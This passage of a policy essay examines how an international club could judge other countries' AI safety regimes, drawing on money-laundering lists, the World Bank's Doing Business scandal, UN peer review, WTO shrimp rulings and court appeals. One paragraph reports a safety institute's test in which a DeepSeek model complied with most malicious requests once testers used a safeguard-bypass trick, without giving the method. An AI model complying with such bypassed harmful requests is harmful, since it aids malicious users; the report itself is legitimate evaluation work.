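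In a statement relayed by the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina (2019), the governments objected that the process had not been transparent or respected the listed countries' right to be heard. The US Treasury had already complained that the Commission gave only cursory reasons, too little notice and no chance to challenge the listing, according to Willkie's *US Treasury comments on EU list* (2019). These objections had some substance, because the Commission began talking to the countries after endorsing its preliminary findings on 23 January, which left them three weeks to respond.

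But the timing suggests that procedure wasn't the whole explanation. In the debate transcribed in the European Parliament's *Necesidad urgente de una lista negra de la UE de terceros países* (2019), the Green member Sven Giegold said that governments had raised no objection to the method for months, until the names began to leak, and that none had disputed the substance of any country assessment. Markus Ferber, a conservative, said he had repeatedly heard the argument that a country should stay off the list because it was an important ally.

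The Commission revised its method and adopted a new list in May 2020. *Commission Issues New List of High-Risk Third Countries* (Wahl, 2020) describes the list as taking more account of international developments. The 22 countries on it, as named by the BVI Beacon, include Botswana, Ghana, Mongolia and Zimbabwe but not Saudi Arabia or any US territory. Successful lobbying by powerful countries could explain these omissions, but so could a move by the Commission towards the FATF's list.

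In a later case, it is just as hard to tell whether politics or progress drove the decision. In July 2025 the European Parliament let the Commission remove the United Arab Emirates from the list, shortly after the EU and the UAE agreed to start free-trade talks. The National (2025), an Emirati newspaper, carried a comment calling the removal "a political decision", and Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025), in *Transparency International deplores EU Parliament failure to oppose UAE delisting*, criticised it because of continuing concerns about money laundering. However, the FATF had already taken the UAE off its grey list in 2024.

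The 2019 vote also shows how political pressure could affect a club body whose members vote on a staff report. The Commission's staff did the assessments and stood by them, but the governments with the final say came under pressure.

### Three changes to China's score

Giving the decision to permanent staff wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The World Bank's staff produced *Doing Business*, which ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about the ranking. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale, reconstructs how the staff came to change the data. The investigators reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

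In 2017 the Bank's leaders were asking member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The new edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before, and a manager approved the text for printing on 16 October.

The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the staff added Hong Kong's data to China's. That would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. A few managers then looked for data they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries' scores. They chose three items, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. When the report came out on 31 October, China was 78th again.

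The lending item shows how this kind of capture can work. Experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, so the managers could raise China's score for it and defend the change as a judgment call. Almost every assessment of Country B's regulator would also be a judgment call, so someone who wanted to admit Country B would only have to interpret a few ambiguous files in its favor.

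The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. In a statement to Devex, Georgieva rejected the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*).

In the 2020 edition of Doing Business, World Bank staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the report measured. Staff also lowered Azerbaijan's score because a senior official didn't believe in its reforms, although the team had checked most of them. A captured adjudicator can therefore wrongly accept a friendly country's regime or wrongly reject the regime of a country that someone in charge dislikes.

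The World Bank's own review of the data changes in its Doing Business report is dated December 2020, more than three years after the first change. Employees told investigators they had feared for their jobs, and some on short-term contracts had feared losing the right to stay in the United States. The Bank ended the report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). An AI club body could lose its credibility the same way, and its members would then have to reconsider every country it had admitted.

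### How gently states review their friends

There is better statistical evidence on peer review than on the other three, because the United Nations records what each state tells every other state about its human rights. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments make recommendations to the country under review, which must state publicly which ones it accepts. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, each graded for severity from 1 (praise or a minimal request) to 3 (a demand for specific change).

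Reviewers choose whether to speak, and friends of the country under review speak more often, so a simple comparison of their comments could mislead. Terman and Voeten therefore used a two-stage model covering 58,224 pairings of a possible reviewer with a reviewed country. The first stage estimates whether the reviewer takes part, which happened in about a quarter of cases. The second estimates how severe its recommendations are on average. The model accounts for lasting differences between countries and for the gap between their human rights records.

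States went easier on their friends. When two countries' UN voting records were closer by one standard deviation (a typical difference between pairs), average severity fell by 0.13 points, equivalent to 13 in every 100 recommendations dropping one level. A formal military alliance lowered severity by a further 0.04. The effects are modest, and allies still made 1,454 recommendations at the highest level.

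Some reviews were much more lopsided. At Tunisia's 2008 review, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to praise its human rights record.

The UN's reviewers are diplomats who each get a few minutes to speak. OECD reviews take longer and involve professional staff, which may leave less room for favours. But an AI club's reviewers could face more pressure than the UN's, because a country doesn't lose market access over a bad UN review.

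Terman and Voeten also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in closeness between two countries made one six percentage points more likely to accept the other's recommendation, and eight points more likely if the recommendation was severe. An ally might therefore be the best country to tell Country B that its regulator needs more engineers, but it would be a worse choice to decide whether Country B should be admitted.

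### Institutes and their governments

No comparable study exists of the AI safety institute network, but its members plainly depend on developers for models and staff. An institute that publishes a result that damages a developer has to ask that developer for access again a few months later. Governments can also interfere, as the White House did when it briefly interrupted the British institute's testing.

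The American institute says it will advocate for US interests in the network, and its tasks since 2025 include guarding against foreign rules that Washington considers too burdensome for American technology. If the network had to decide whether a US regime was comparable, one of the members making the decision would also be representing the US.

This institute has already tested a rival country's models. In autumn 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Some developers of open models dismissed the report as political.

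The 94% figure may well be accurate. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. That makes the measurement easier to trust than the institute's choice of what to measure and whom to compare. Outsiders couldn't repeat a test of a closed model from Country B in the same way, so they would have to trust an institute whose government might be promoting a competitor.

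### What two loyal votes can do

A small bias can matter a great deal when it affects the same few votes every time. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five assessors vote on a regime and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. If two of them always approve because the applicant is their ally, the panel refuses a weak regime only when the other three are all right, which has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%.

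The same arithmetic gives a rough test of several remedies.

| Panel and rule | Weak regime refused | Good regime admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent assessors, simple majority | 84% | 84% |
| Two always approve, simple majority | 34% | 97% |
| Those two step aside and three vote | 78% | 78% |
| One always approves, one always refuses, simple majority | 78% | 78% |
| Two always approve, four votes needed to admit | 78% | 78% |
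| No allies on the panel, four votes needed to admit | 97% | 53% |

Recusal, in which biased assessors step aside, more than doubles the chance of refusing a weak regime. But the club would have to decide who counts as biased. A rule that excluded only formal military allies would miss much of the leniency that Terman and Voeten found, which followed voting patterns more closely than treaties. If most of the club's members were close to the applicant, recusal would leave few of them to vote.

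A mixed panel with one friend and one rival does equally well in the example because their votes cancel out, but the club would have to choose them deliberately. If three of ten members are Country B's allies and the club draws five assessors by lot, there is a 50% chance that at least two are allies.

Requiring four votes for approval also offsets two votes cast out of loyalty, but a good regime with no allies on the panel would then be approved only 53% of the time.

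### Publicity and money

Disclosing votes may not prevent favouritism. UN recommendations are already published with the name of the state that made them, and states still go easy on their friends. Publicity may even encourage this, since Terman and Voeten think gentle reviews partly signal commitment to a valued partner. A secret ballot would protect a small member from threats like those Riyadh reportedly made, but it would also prevent that member's voters from finding out that their government had let in a dangerous model.

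Publishing the evidence looks more promising, especially for a club body. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank write down its method, keep rankings within the team until they were final, have outsiders audit the data, and consider releasing the data to researchers. Under those rules, Kim's aides would not have known in time that China was 85th, and an auditor could have asked why three items changed after the report had gone to print. An AI club could go further and publish the staff's recommendation before the vote, so that members would have to explain any departure from it. Giegold made a similar request in 2019, when he called on the Commission to publish all its country assessments.

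Some of the evidence about an AI regulator would have to stay secret. Publication also does not stop pressure that an adjudicator openly admits to. Anyone could read in the Swiss decisions, for example, that recognition depended on a different treaty. To prevent such conditions, the club would need a rule that findings may rest only on safety, and someone outside the adjudicator with the power to enforce it.

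A club body would be less exposed to political pressure if its members funded it by a fixed formula, set for several years at a time. Its director would then not have to ask the closest ally of the country under review for money in the month of the decision. The body should also give its assessors permanent jobs and avoid selling advice to the countries it judges. Keeping advice separate is harder than it sounds, because a club would want somebody to help poorer countries build up their regulators, and a body that both helped and judged them would be assessing the results of its own advice.

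More money would help the other adjudicators less. A trade ministry already has a secure budget, but its government also wants other things from the applicant. AI safety institutes would gain more from a legal right to test models, because they could then publish a bad result without worrying that the developer would withhold its next model.

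## What appeal would a refused country have?

The closest thing to an international ruling on how to make a comparability finding fairly comes from a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute about shrimp.

### The shrimp rulings

Section 609, an American law, bans imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles. In the 1990s an exporting country could escape the ban if the State Department certified that its programme for protecting turtles was comparable to the American one. In practice, the country had to make its trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles out of the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In October 1998 its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, ruled against the United States.

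The judges accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade, but objected to how the Americans had applied the restriction. American officials demanded essentially the same programme as their own without asking whether it suited the exporting country. They turned away shrimp caught with the approved devices if it came from an uncertified country. They also gave fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt, but gave the rest only four months.

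The procedure was worse. An applicant had no formal chance to speak or to answer arguments against it. A refused country received no written reasons, could not appeal, and learned the result by not finding its name on a published list. The Appellate Body called the process "singularly informal and casual".

The United States rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify without excluder devices if its programme was "comparable in effectiveness". A country that seemed likely to fail would get a preliminary notice that gave reasons, suggested changes and invited a reply. Malaysia challenged the new guidelines too, but lost in October 2001, when the Appellate Body approved them on condition that the United States kept making serious efforts to negotiate an agreement on turtles.

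Read together, the rulings suggest that an importing state judging foreign AI regimes should at least:

- accept a different kind of regime if it protects people about as well
- give similar applicants similar deadlines and help
- try to negotiate before shutting anyone out
- tell an applicant why it is likely to fail, and hear its reply, before deciding
- send it a written decision with reasons
- let it take the decision to an independent reviewer

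The early notice would matter most to Country B, whose regulator has never blocked a release. Country B would have no specific claim to rebut if the notice cited only "insufficient enforcement". But if the stated reason was that nobody had acted on two alarming evaluation reports, the regulator could produce the emails in which it made the developers fix their models.

The rulings also address whether a refused country can still export individual products that meet the standard. The 1999 guidelines let in shrimp caught with excluder devices even if the exporting country had no certificate. An American court held that this violated Section 609, although the guidelines stayed in force while the WTO case went on. An AI club that wanted to admit individually tested models from refused countries should write that into its law from the start.

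### Whether the WTO could still enforce them

Country B couldn't count on a binding ruling today. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017, and since 11 December 2019 the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal, as the EU complained in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time. The United States refused again because it believes the judges invented obligations members never agreed to, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

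Panels still hear cases at the first stage. But a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges, and the panel's ruling then never becomes binding.

Some WTO members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. The scheme's 62 members cover 60.4% of world trade and include the EU, Britain, China and Japan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten, hear each appeal. But both sides must have joined, and the United States and India have not, as *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* notes. If Country B had joined, it could get a binding ruling against the EU but not against the United States. A club could avoid this problem by requiring its members to accept arbitration over their findings.

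The importing state might also argue that it refused on national security grounds. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in a few situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs.

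A state worried that foreign models could help someone build a biological weapon has a better security argument than one worried about steel. It would still have to show that its case was one of the listed situations, and an understaffed regulator in a friendly country would be hard to call an international emergency. The exception for protecting human life or health might fit better, but it carries the same ban on arbitrary discrimination that the United States broke in 1998.

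It isn't clear which WTO rules would apply. The GATT covers goods, but a model that runs on a server in Country B looks more like a service. Under the separate agreement on services, how far each member must open its market depends on commitments that most members made in the 1990s, for categories such as computer services. Nobody has settled whether those categories include access to a frontier model, or how to treat model weights that a customer downloads. Country B could use one rule in the services agreement, which requires a member that recognises one country's standards to give other members the chance to show that theirs deserve recognition too.

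### Suing over a refusal

Only governments can bring a WTO case, and the shrimp dispute lasted more than five years from the worldwide ban to the last ruling. National courts can be much quicker. In October 2025 American importers and restaurants sued over the refusal of swimming crab from Vietnam, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and the Philippines under the marine mammal rules (National Fisheries Institute's *Complaint* (2025)). Three weeks later the government settled, agreeing to postpone the import ban for these fisheries and reconsider, so no judge ruled on whether the refusals were lawful.

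In May 2026 the agency accepted three of the four countries and refused the Philippines again. Environmental groups had meanwhile sued to stop the delay. According to the US Court of International Trade's *Opinion and Order* (2026), they argued that the agency's own regulations keep a ban in effect during reconsideration. The court never decided the point, because by August the agency had finished reconsidering and the dispute was over. Philippine crab had kept arriving until 11 June, more than five months after the ban was originally due to start.

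American customers sued, not the refused governments. An AI company in Country B might find similar allies among the hospitals and software firms that already use its models. If it had never sold anything in the club, nobody there would have a reason to pay for a lawsuit.

Refused governments may be able to sue for themselves in some places. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions that restricted exports to it. But a country can only challenge a decision that has been made, and the GDPR gives it no right to an assessment. If the EU treated AI regimes the same way, the Commission could avoid a lawsuit by never starting an assessment of Country B.

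### Suing over an acceptance

The same American court has heard several challenges to findings that allowed fish imports. In November 2022 it banned imports from two New Zealand fisheries to protect the Māui dolphin, of which only about 50 remain. The agency issued a new favourable finding in January 2024, the court lifted the ban that April, and another environmental group sued.

In *Opinion and Order*, Choe-Groves (2025) set that finding aside. The judge noted that the agency's explanation was seven pages long and gave little evidence. New Zealand had answered "no" on its application when asked whether it had an overarching rule aimed at bringing accidental deaths close to zero. The agency approved the application without discussing that answer.

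By March 2026 the agency had issued another favourable finding, this time with 67 pages of reasons, and the group sued again. Choe-Groves (2026), in another *Opinion and Order*, let the case proceed but refused to ban the fish in the meantime. An American court reviewing such a finding asks only whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its conclusion rationally. Under that test, the judge provisionally accepted the agency's reliance on population targets that don't bind New Zealand's government and on estimates based on data from the 2020–21 season.

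The lawsuits got the agency to explain itself, but it is much less certain that they helped any dolphins. A New Zealand official told the court that the government hadn't changed its fishing rules for the area during the 17-month ban. The United States buys only about 8% of the country's exports of wild-caught finfish. Each new finding also ended the case about the previous one, so the group had to start again each time.

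More cases are coming. Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed jointly with two other groups in May, challenges favourable findings for fisheries in Norway, India, Britain and five other places.

European judges have examined foreign law itself more closely. Complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, led the Court of Justice to strike down two findings on American data protection, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Both times the court concluded that American surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and legal redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The court could be this strict because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. Safe Harbor had been in use for 15 years when the court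 struck it down.

The third American finding, adopted in 2023, has survived so far. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court upheld the finding on 3 September 2025 without first deciding whether Latombe had the right to bring the case, as Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* explains. It judged American law as it stood when the Commission made the finding, so later changes in Washington didn't count, and it is up to the Commission to notice when protection gets worse.

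Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). No ruling is known as of December 2026. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) calls the finding politically fragile and notes that the higher court has not yet tested it.

In the United States, a case like these would be harder to bring against an AI finding. The dolphin group had to show that its members were losing something concrete and that a ban would probably help. Someone who fears that a model from Country B may one day cause a disaster can't easily show either.

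### When there is nobody to sue

A country that the FATF puts on its list can't ask a judge to take it off. The FATF has no founding treaty, and its lists are formally only requests to governments. The country can fix the faults listed in its action plan and ask the assessors to return to check. The institute network is just as informal. If its members published a report with damning test results for Country B's best model, Country B could ask for another test, but the report itself would not exclude anything from any market.

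A club body would probably be created by a treaty that gave it immunity from national courts. Governments grant this immunity because an organisation serving ten countries can't work if one country's judges can overrule it. But the immunity would leave a refused country with only the appeals that the members choose to create.

Courts can still review how governments carry out a body's decisions. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had put him on a terrorism list. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that it couldn't overturn the UN listing, but it struck down the EU's freeze because nobody had told him what the evidence was or let him answer it. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests to be removed from the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all the committee's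 members reject it or one member refers it to the Council.

Country B could try the same approach by suing a member state that applied the club's refusal. But if it won in one country and lost in nine, the club would no longer have a common finding. The members would do better to set up a proper appeal before a court forces them to.

### An appeal for an AI club

The club could keep a pool of perhaps fifteen people who don't work for the adjudicator, including judges, former regulators and model evaluators, and draw three by lot for each appeal. At least one of the three should be an evaluator, or the panel will have to take the adjudicator's word on every technical point.

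The refused government should be able to appeal, as should its developers and their customers inside the club. The panel should also hear people who think the club has accepted a regime that is too weak. They shouldn't have to prove that the decision will harm them personally, but they should have to bring specific evidence, such as a serious incident that the home regulator ignored. Without that requirement, competitors would appeal against every acceptance to delay it.

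The appeal panel should vary how closely it reviews a decision. Losing countries will want it to decide the whole case again, which would make it a second adjudicator with less time and fewer staff. But a panel that looked only at procedure could uphold a bad decision because the adjudicator had defended it carefully and at length.

| Part of the finding | What the panel would do | An error it could correct |
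|---|---|---|
| What the foreign law requires | Read the law and decide for itself | The adjudicator overlooked a power to block releases |
| Whether the authorities apply it | Check that the evidence supports the conclusion | The adjudicator ignored records of three delayed models |
| What access should follow | Check for irrelevant reasons and unequal treatment | A member refused access because of a quarrel over fishing rights |

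The panel would let governments decide how much risk is acceptable. If it found an error in the evidence, it would normally send the case back with a deadline of, say, 60 days. It should keep the case open until it has seen the new finding, so that nobody has to start again as the dolphin group did.

Secret evidence is harder to handle, for example when an intelligence agency has told the adjudicator that Country B's regulator hid an incident. Kadi's case shows what happens if the club says nothing about the evidence, but full disclosure might expose a source. British courts use special advocates in such cases, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the excluded party. They usually can't discuss it with their client afterwards, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation. The club should therefore also give Country B a summary specific enough to answer, including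 at least the date and the kind of incident. If the agency won't allow even that, the club should have to justify the refusal with other evidence.

The club must also decide whether a refusal applies during the appeal. Three of the four crab refusals were not upheld on reconsideration. If a club's refusals were that unreliable, a refused regime would have a 25% chance of being too weak. Admitting it during the appeal would then do as much expected harm as keeping it out if a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false refusal. But 25% is probably too low for refusals in general, because the importers presumably sued over the ones they thought they could overturn. With frontier models, a false acceptance could also be far more than three times as bad. Both are reasons to keep a new applicant out until it wins its appeal.

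A country losing existing access is in a different position, because hospitals and companies may depend on its models. The club could let existing models stay and block new ones, as the United States did with Costa Rican flights, unless the adjudicator showed the panel an urgent danger. It could do the same when an outsider successfully challenges an acceptance. In 2020 the Court of Justice gave companies no time to adjust when it struck down Privacy Shield. Those companies could still use contract clauses to keep sending data, but such clauses wouldn't let a hospital keep using a blocked diagnostic model.

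## Would countries outside the club accept the verdict?

A country whose regime is found not comparable has less to complain about if it got written reasons, a hearing and an appeal, but it may still deny that the club had any right to judge it. Whether it accepts the finding also depends on whether it had a say in writing the rules and judging who meets them, which political scientists call input legitimacy, and whether the results look competent and fair, which they call output legitimacy.

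Countries often comply with decisions they don't accept. Nearly every nation on NOAA Fisheries' list applied for a finding, though probably few of them thought the United States should judge how their fisheries affect dolphins. Grudging paperwork may be enough to assess a fishery, but an AI adjudicator would need more from Country B, the hypothetical applicant. Country B's inspectors would have to talk frankly, hand over files on embarrassing incidents and persuade developers to lend their models. A resentful government could answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything more.

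### Scoring the four adjudicators

The scores below run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and reflect the point of view of countries outside the club. They are rough judgments based mostly on other fields, since no AI club exists.

| | Having a say | Competent and fair results |
|---|---|---|
| Importing state | 1: outsiders can answer questions and object, but another country's government decides | 3: careful at its best, but open to unrelated quarrels, as the Swiss stock exchanges found |
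| Club body | 2: outsiders have no vote, though they may be able to join and get one | 3: one procedure for everybody, but no record yet in AI |
| Peer review | 4 for countries that also review others, 2 for the rest | 3: good at examining practice, but states go easy on their friends |
| Institute network | 1: ten members would decide for the whole world | 4 for tests of models, 2 for findings on regimes |

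The importing state gets a 1 for participation because it answers to its own voters, which is also why those voters may prefer it. A club body's score for results could rise if it audited its most powerful members by the same procedure as everyone else, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does with the United States. The score could also collapse, as confidence in the World Bank's rankings did.

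Peer review allows the most participation because a government judged this year can send examiners to judge another next year. A club could extend this to countries that aren't members. The FATF already does so through its regional bodies, in which countries that aren't FATF members review their neighbours. These countries still work from recommendations on which FATF members have the final say.

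The institute network has the widest gap between its two scores. Brazil, one of the few countries with much binding law on general-purpose AI, doesn't belong to the network. Brazilian officials might trust the network's measurements of a model but not see why its members should decide whether Brazil's law is good enough.

### The call for a new international body

In September 2026 a group of leaders proposed working through the United Nations, where every country has a seat. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, they ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification". The institution would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

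This wording does not commit anyone to creating the new body, and it leaves open whether that body would verify models, companies or whole regimes. Only a body that verified regimes could serve as an AI club's adjudicator, much as the proposed International AI Organization would.

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland led the call. It launched on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries, and by 13 October the number had passed 30. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September.

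The supporters were more varied than the institute network's members. Five of the network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. So did the leaders or foreign ministers of Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, none of which belongs to the network. No Latin American leader was on the first list.

But the proposed body would have trouble verifying much without the United States and China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose report Brookings summarises.

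In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but doubts that the world needs a new central institution. Few public bodies can test a frontier model, so governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. Komaitis wants countries to build their own expertise first and then connect it.

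Komaitis proposes an arrangement for AI modelled on internet security. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. A coordination centre followed, as did separate response teams in companies, universities and governments, with no world authority over them. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began helping the teams share information across borders. The AI version would have common evaluation standards, controlled access to models, and accreditation to show that an institute can handle them securely. A researcher in Nairobi might then catch a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley had missed.

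This would make a finding easier for outsiders to accept, because a country with its own evaluators could check the evidence itself. But incident-response teams mostly share the goal of stopping the attack, and nobody loses a market by sharing a warning. A comparability finding leaves someone worse off, and somebody would still have to make it, however closely the institutes' measurements agreed. Accreditation raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since somebody has to decide which institutes are good enough.

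The internet was also less decentralised than the comparison suggests. Komaitis cites ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, as one of several bodies with narrow roles. Until 2016 ICANN did its central work under a contract with the US government, and other governments resented this for years.

### What the United States and China want

The two leading AI powers are building separate coalitions. Brookings describes them in a briefing on the summer 2026 summits and in a summary of anonymous remarks from a closed discussion.

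Pax Silica, the American coalition for securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. A US executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

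China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present China as a partner that will help other countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. Participants in the discussion noted that the organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones, and thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

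Neither coalition, as Brookings describes it, would judge anyone's safety rules. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that G20 ministers, including China's, unanimously backed a set of American-led principles in September. Those principles would make an adjudicator harder to create. TechRepublic attributes the agreement between the United States and China to tactics, since light rules help both countries protect their market positions.

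Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House in December, Krasodomski (2026) sees this as a chance for Britain to lead on global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, but only if the United States and China take part. At the UN in September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already offered the country as an "honest broker". Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

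Burnham's proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A version that both Washington and Beijing signed would probably be short and vague, but it could still help a club. If either country objected to a demand for independent checks, the club could reply that the country had already endorsed the principle. Because the text was vague, both countries could still dispute what counts as independent, and neither is likely to let a club body decide.

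Britain may also find it hard to look neutral. It coordinates the institute network, which includes the United States but not China, and Burnham said in his pitch at the UN, "We are America's closest ally".

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) is less hopeful about persuasion. It argues that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety. The participants in the Brookings discussion suggested smaller steps. They doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download. Officials who had handled incidents together might trust each other's evidence more, even if they never agreed on who should judge each country's safety regime.

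### What the network's verdict would mean to outsiders

The institute network's ten founding members do not include China, India, any Latin American country or any African country except Kenya. A refusal to recognise their AI safety regimes as comparable would affect the absent countries in different ways.

China would see the verdict as a rival's. After the Commerce Secretary used the American institute's tests of DeepSeek to advertise American AI, Chinese officials would expect the network's findings to be used the same way, however sound its measurements were. They could also ask their own organisation to declare China's regime comparable. Two sets of findings, each recognised by only one side, would split standards and disrupt AI supply chains, which Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn could happen under competing regimes led by the G7 and China.

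India might be easier to win over than its absence suggests. It challenged the American shrimp rules at the WTO when they came as an ultimatum, but it accepted the OECD's rules for sharing chemical test data, which were also written elsewhere, when they came with a place in the system, even though it isn't an OECD member. Two cases don't prove much about how India would treat an AI club, but a club would do well to offer it a similar place.

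Most African countries have no frontier developer for a club to refuse, but a verdict on another country could still hurt them. Suppose a company in Ghana builds medical software on a free Chinese model and sells it to European clinics. If the club refused China's regime and banned products that contain Chinese models, the company would lose those customers, although Ghana's regulator had done nothing wrong. Ghana's government would have had no seat in the network that decided. Ghana has been on a foreign list before, the EU's 2020 money-laundering list, which did not include Saudi Arabia.

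Many governments also have other priorities. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A club that offers these governments only a test would not help them build that capacity.

An outsider can work with a member without joining the network. In November, Norway and Britain signed a non-binding letter of intent under which Norway's national AI hub would seek to work more closely with the British institute on testing, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). But Norway is rich and has close ties to Britain. Poorer countries with weaker ties to the network's members would find such an arrangement harder to get.

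### Judging countries by rules they didn't write

The best argument for letting a club judge outsiders is that its own public bears the risk. A country can inspect imported meat without giving foreign farmers a vote on its hygiene rules. People in the club's member states also have no say in the laws of outside countries, yet those laws could expose them to harm if one of those countries releases a dangerous model. Waiting for everyone to agree could be worse. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator, which would let the least careful governments set the standard.

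The argument against is that a meat exporter can usually sell somewhere else, but Country B could hardly turn down the terms of a club that contained most of the world's rich markets. Those terms would work much like a law passed by a foreign parliament. People who write rules for others also tend to base them on their own practices. A large developer in a member state might barely notice the cost of an outside audit that would ruin a small company in Nairobi. Members may also exempt themselves from what they demand of outsiders, such as independent testing before release, which the EU's AI Act does not require.

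The club's case is strongest when a rule protects the public in its member states. A requirement that developers stop their models from helping people make biological weapons clearly does, and Country B's own citizens would probably want it too, so the club can justify it even to an outsider that had no vote on it. A requirement to hire evaluators accredited in a member state mostly protects those evaluators from competition, and the club would struggle to justify it even to a country that had a vote on it.

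Countries outside the club could have a say without a veto. The club could publish its draft standard, invite objections from any government and answer them in writing before adopting it. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister propose a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, so that poorer governments and researchers can attend such discussions. They also suggest that a few countries with different rules run joint trials of AI products "on equal footing". Such a trial would let Country B's regulator show how it handles a problem and let the club's regulators find out whether their own way is better.

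The club should also apply the standard to its own members first and publish the results. Some members would probably do badly on at least one requirement, and would then have to change their law or admit that the requirement wasn't essential. Either would be awkward, but Country B would have much less reason to think the club had written the standard to keep it out.

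## Can any adjudicator keep up with frontier models?

A club that tests its standard on its own members first, and answers outsiders' objections before adopting it, will take longer to reach its first finding, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. Google alone released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026.

### How long the procedures take

| Procedure | What the period covers | Length |
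|---|---|---|
| EU data finding on Japan | Start of talks in early 2017 to adoption in January 2019 | 2 years |
| EU data finding on South Korea | Start of talks in early 2017 to adoption in December 2021 | Almost 5 years |
| EU data finding on Brazil | Formal launch on 5 September 2025 to adoption on 26 January 2026 | Under 5 months |
| US marine mammal findings | Final rule in August 2016 to import bans on 1 January 2026 | Over 9 years |
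| FATF evaluation of one country | Start of the evaluation to the finished report | Up to about 18 months |
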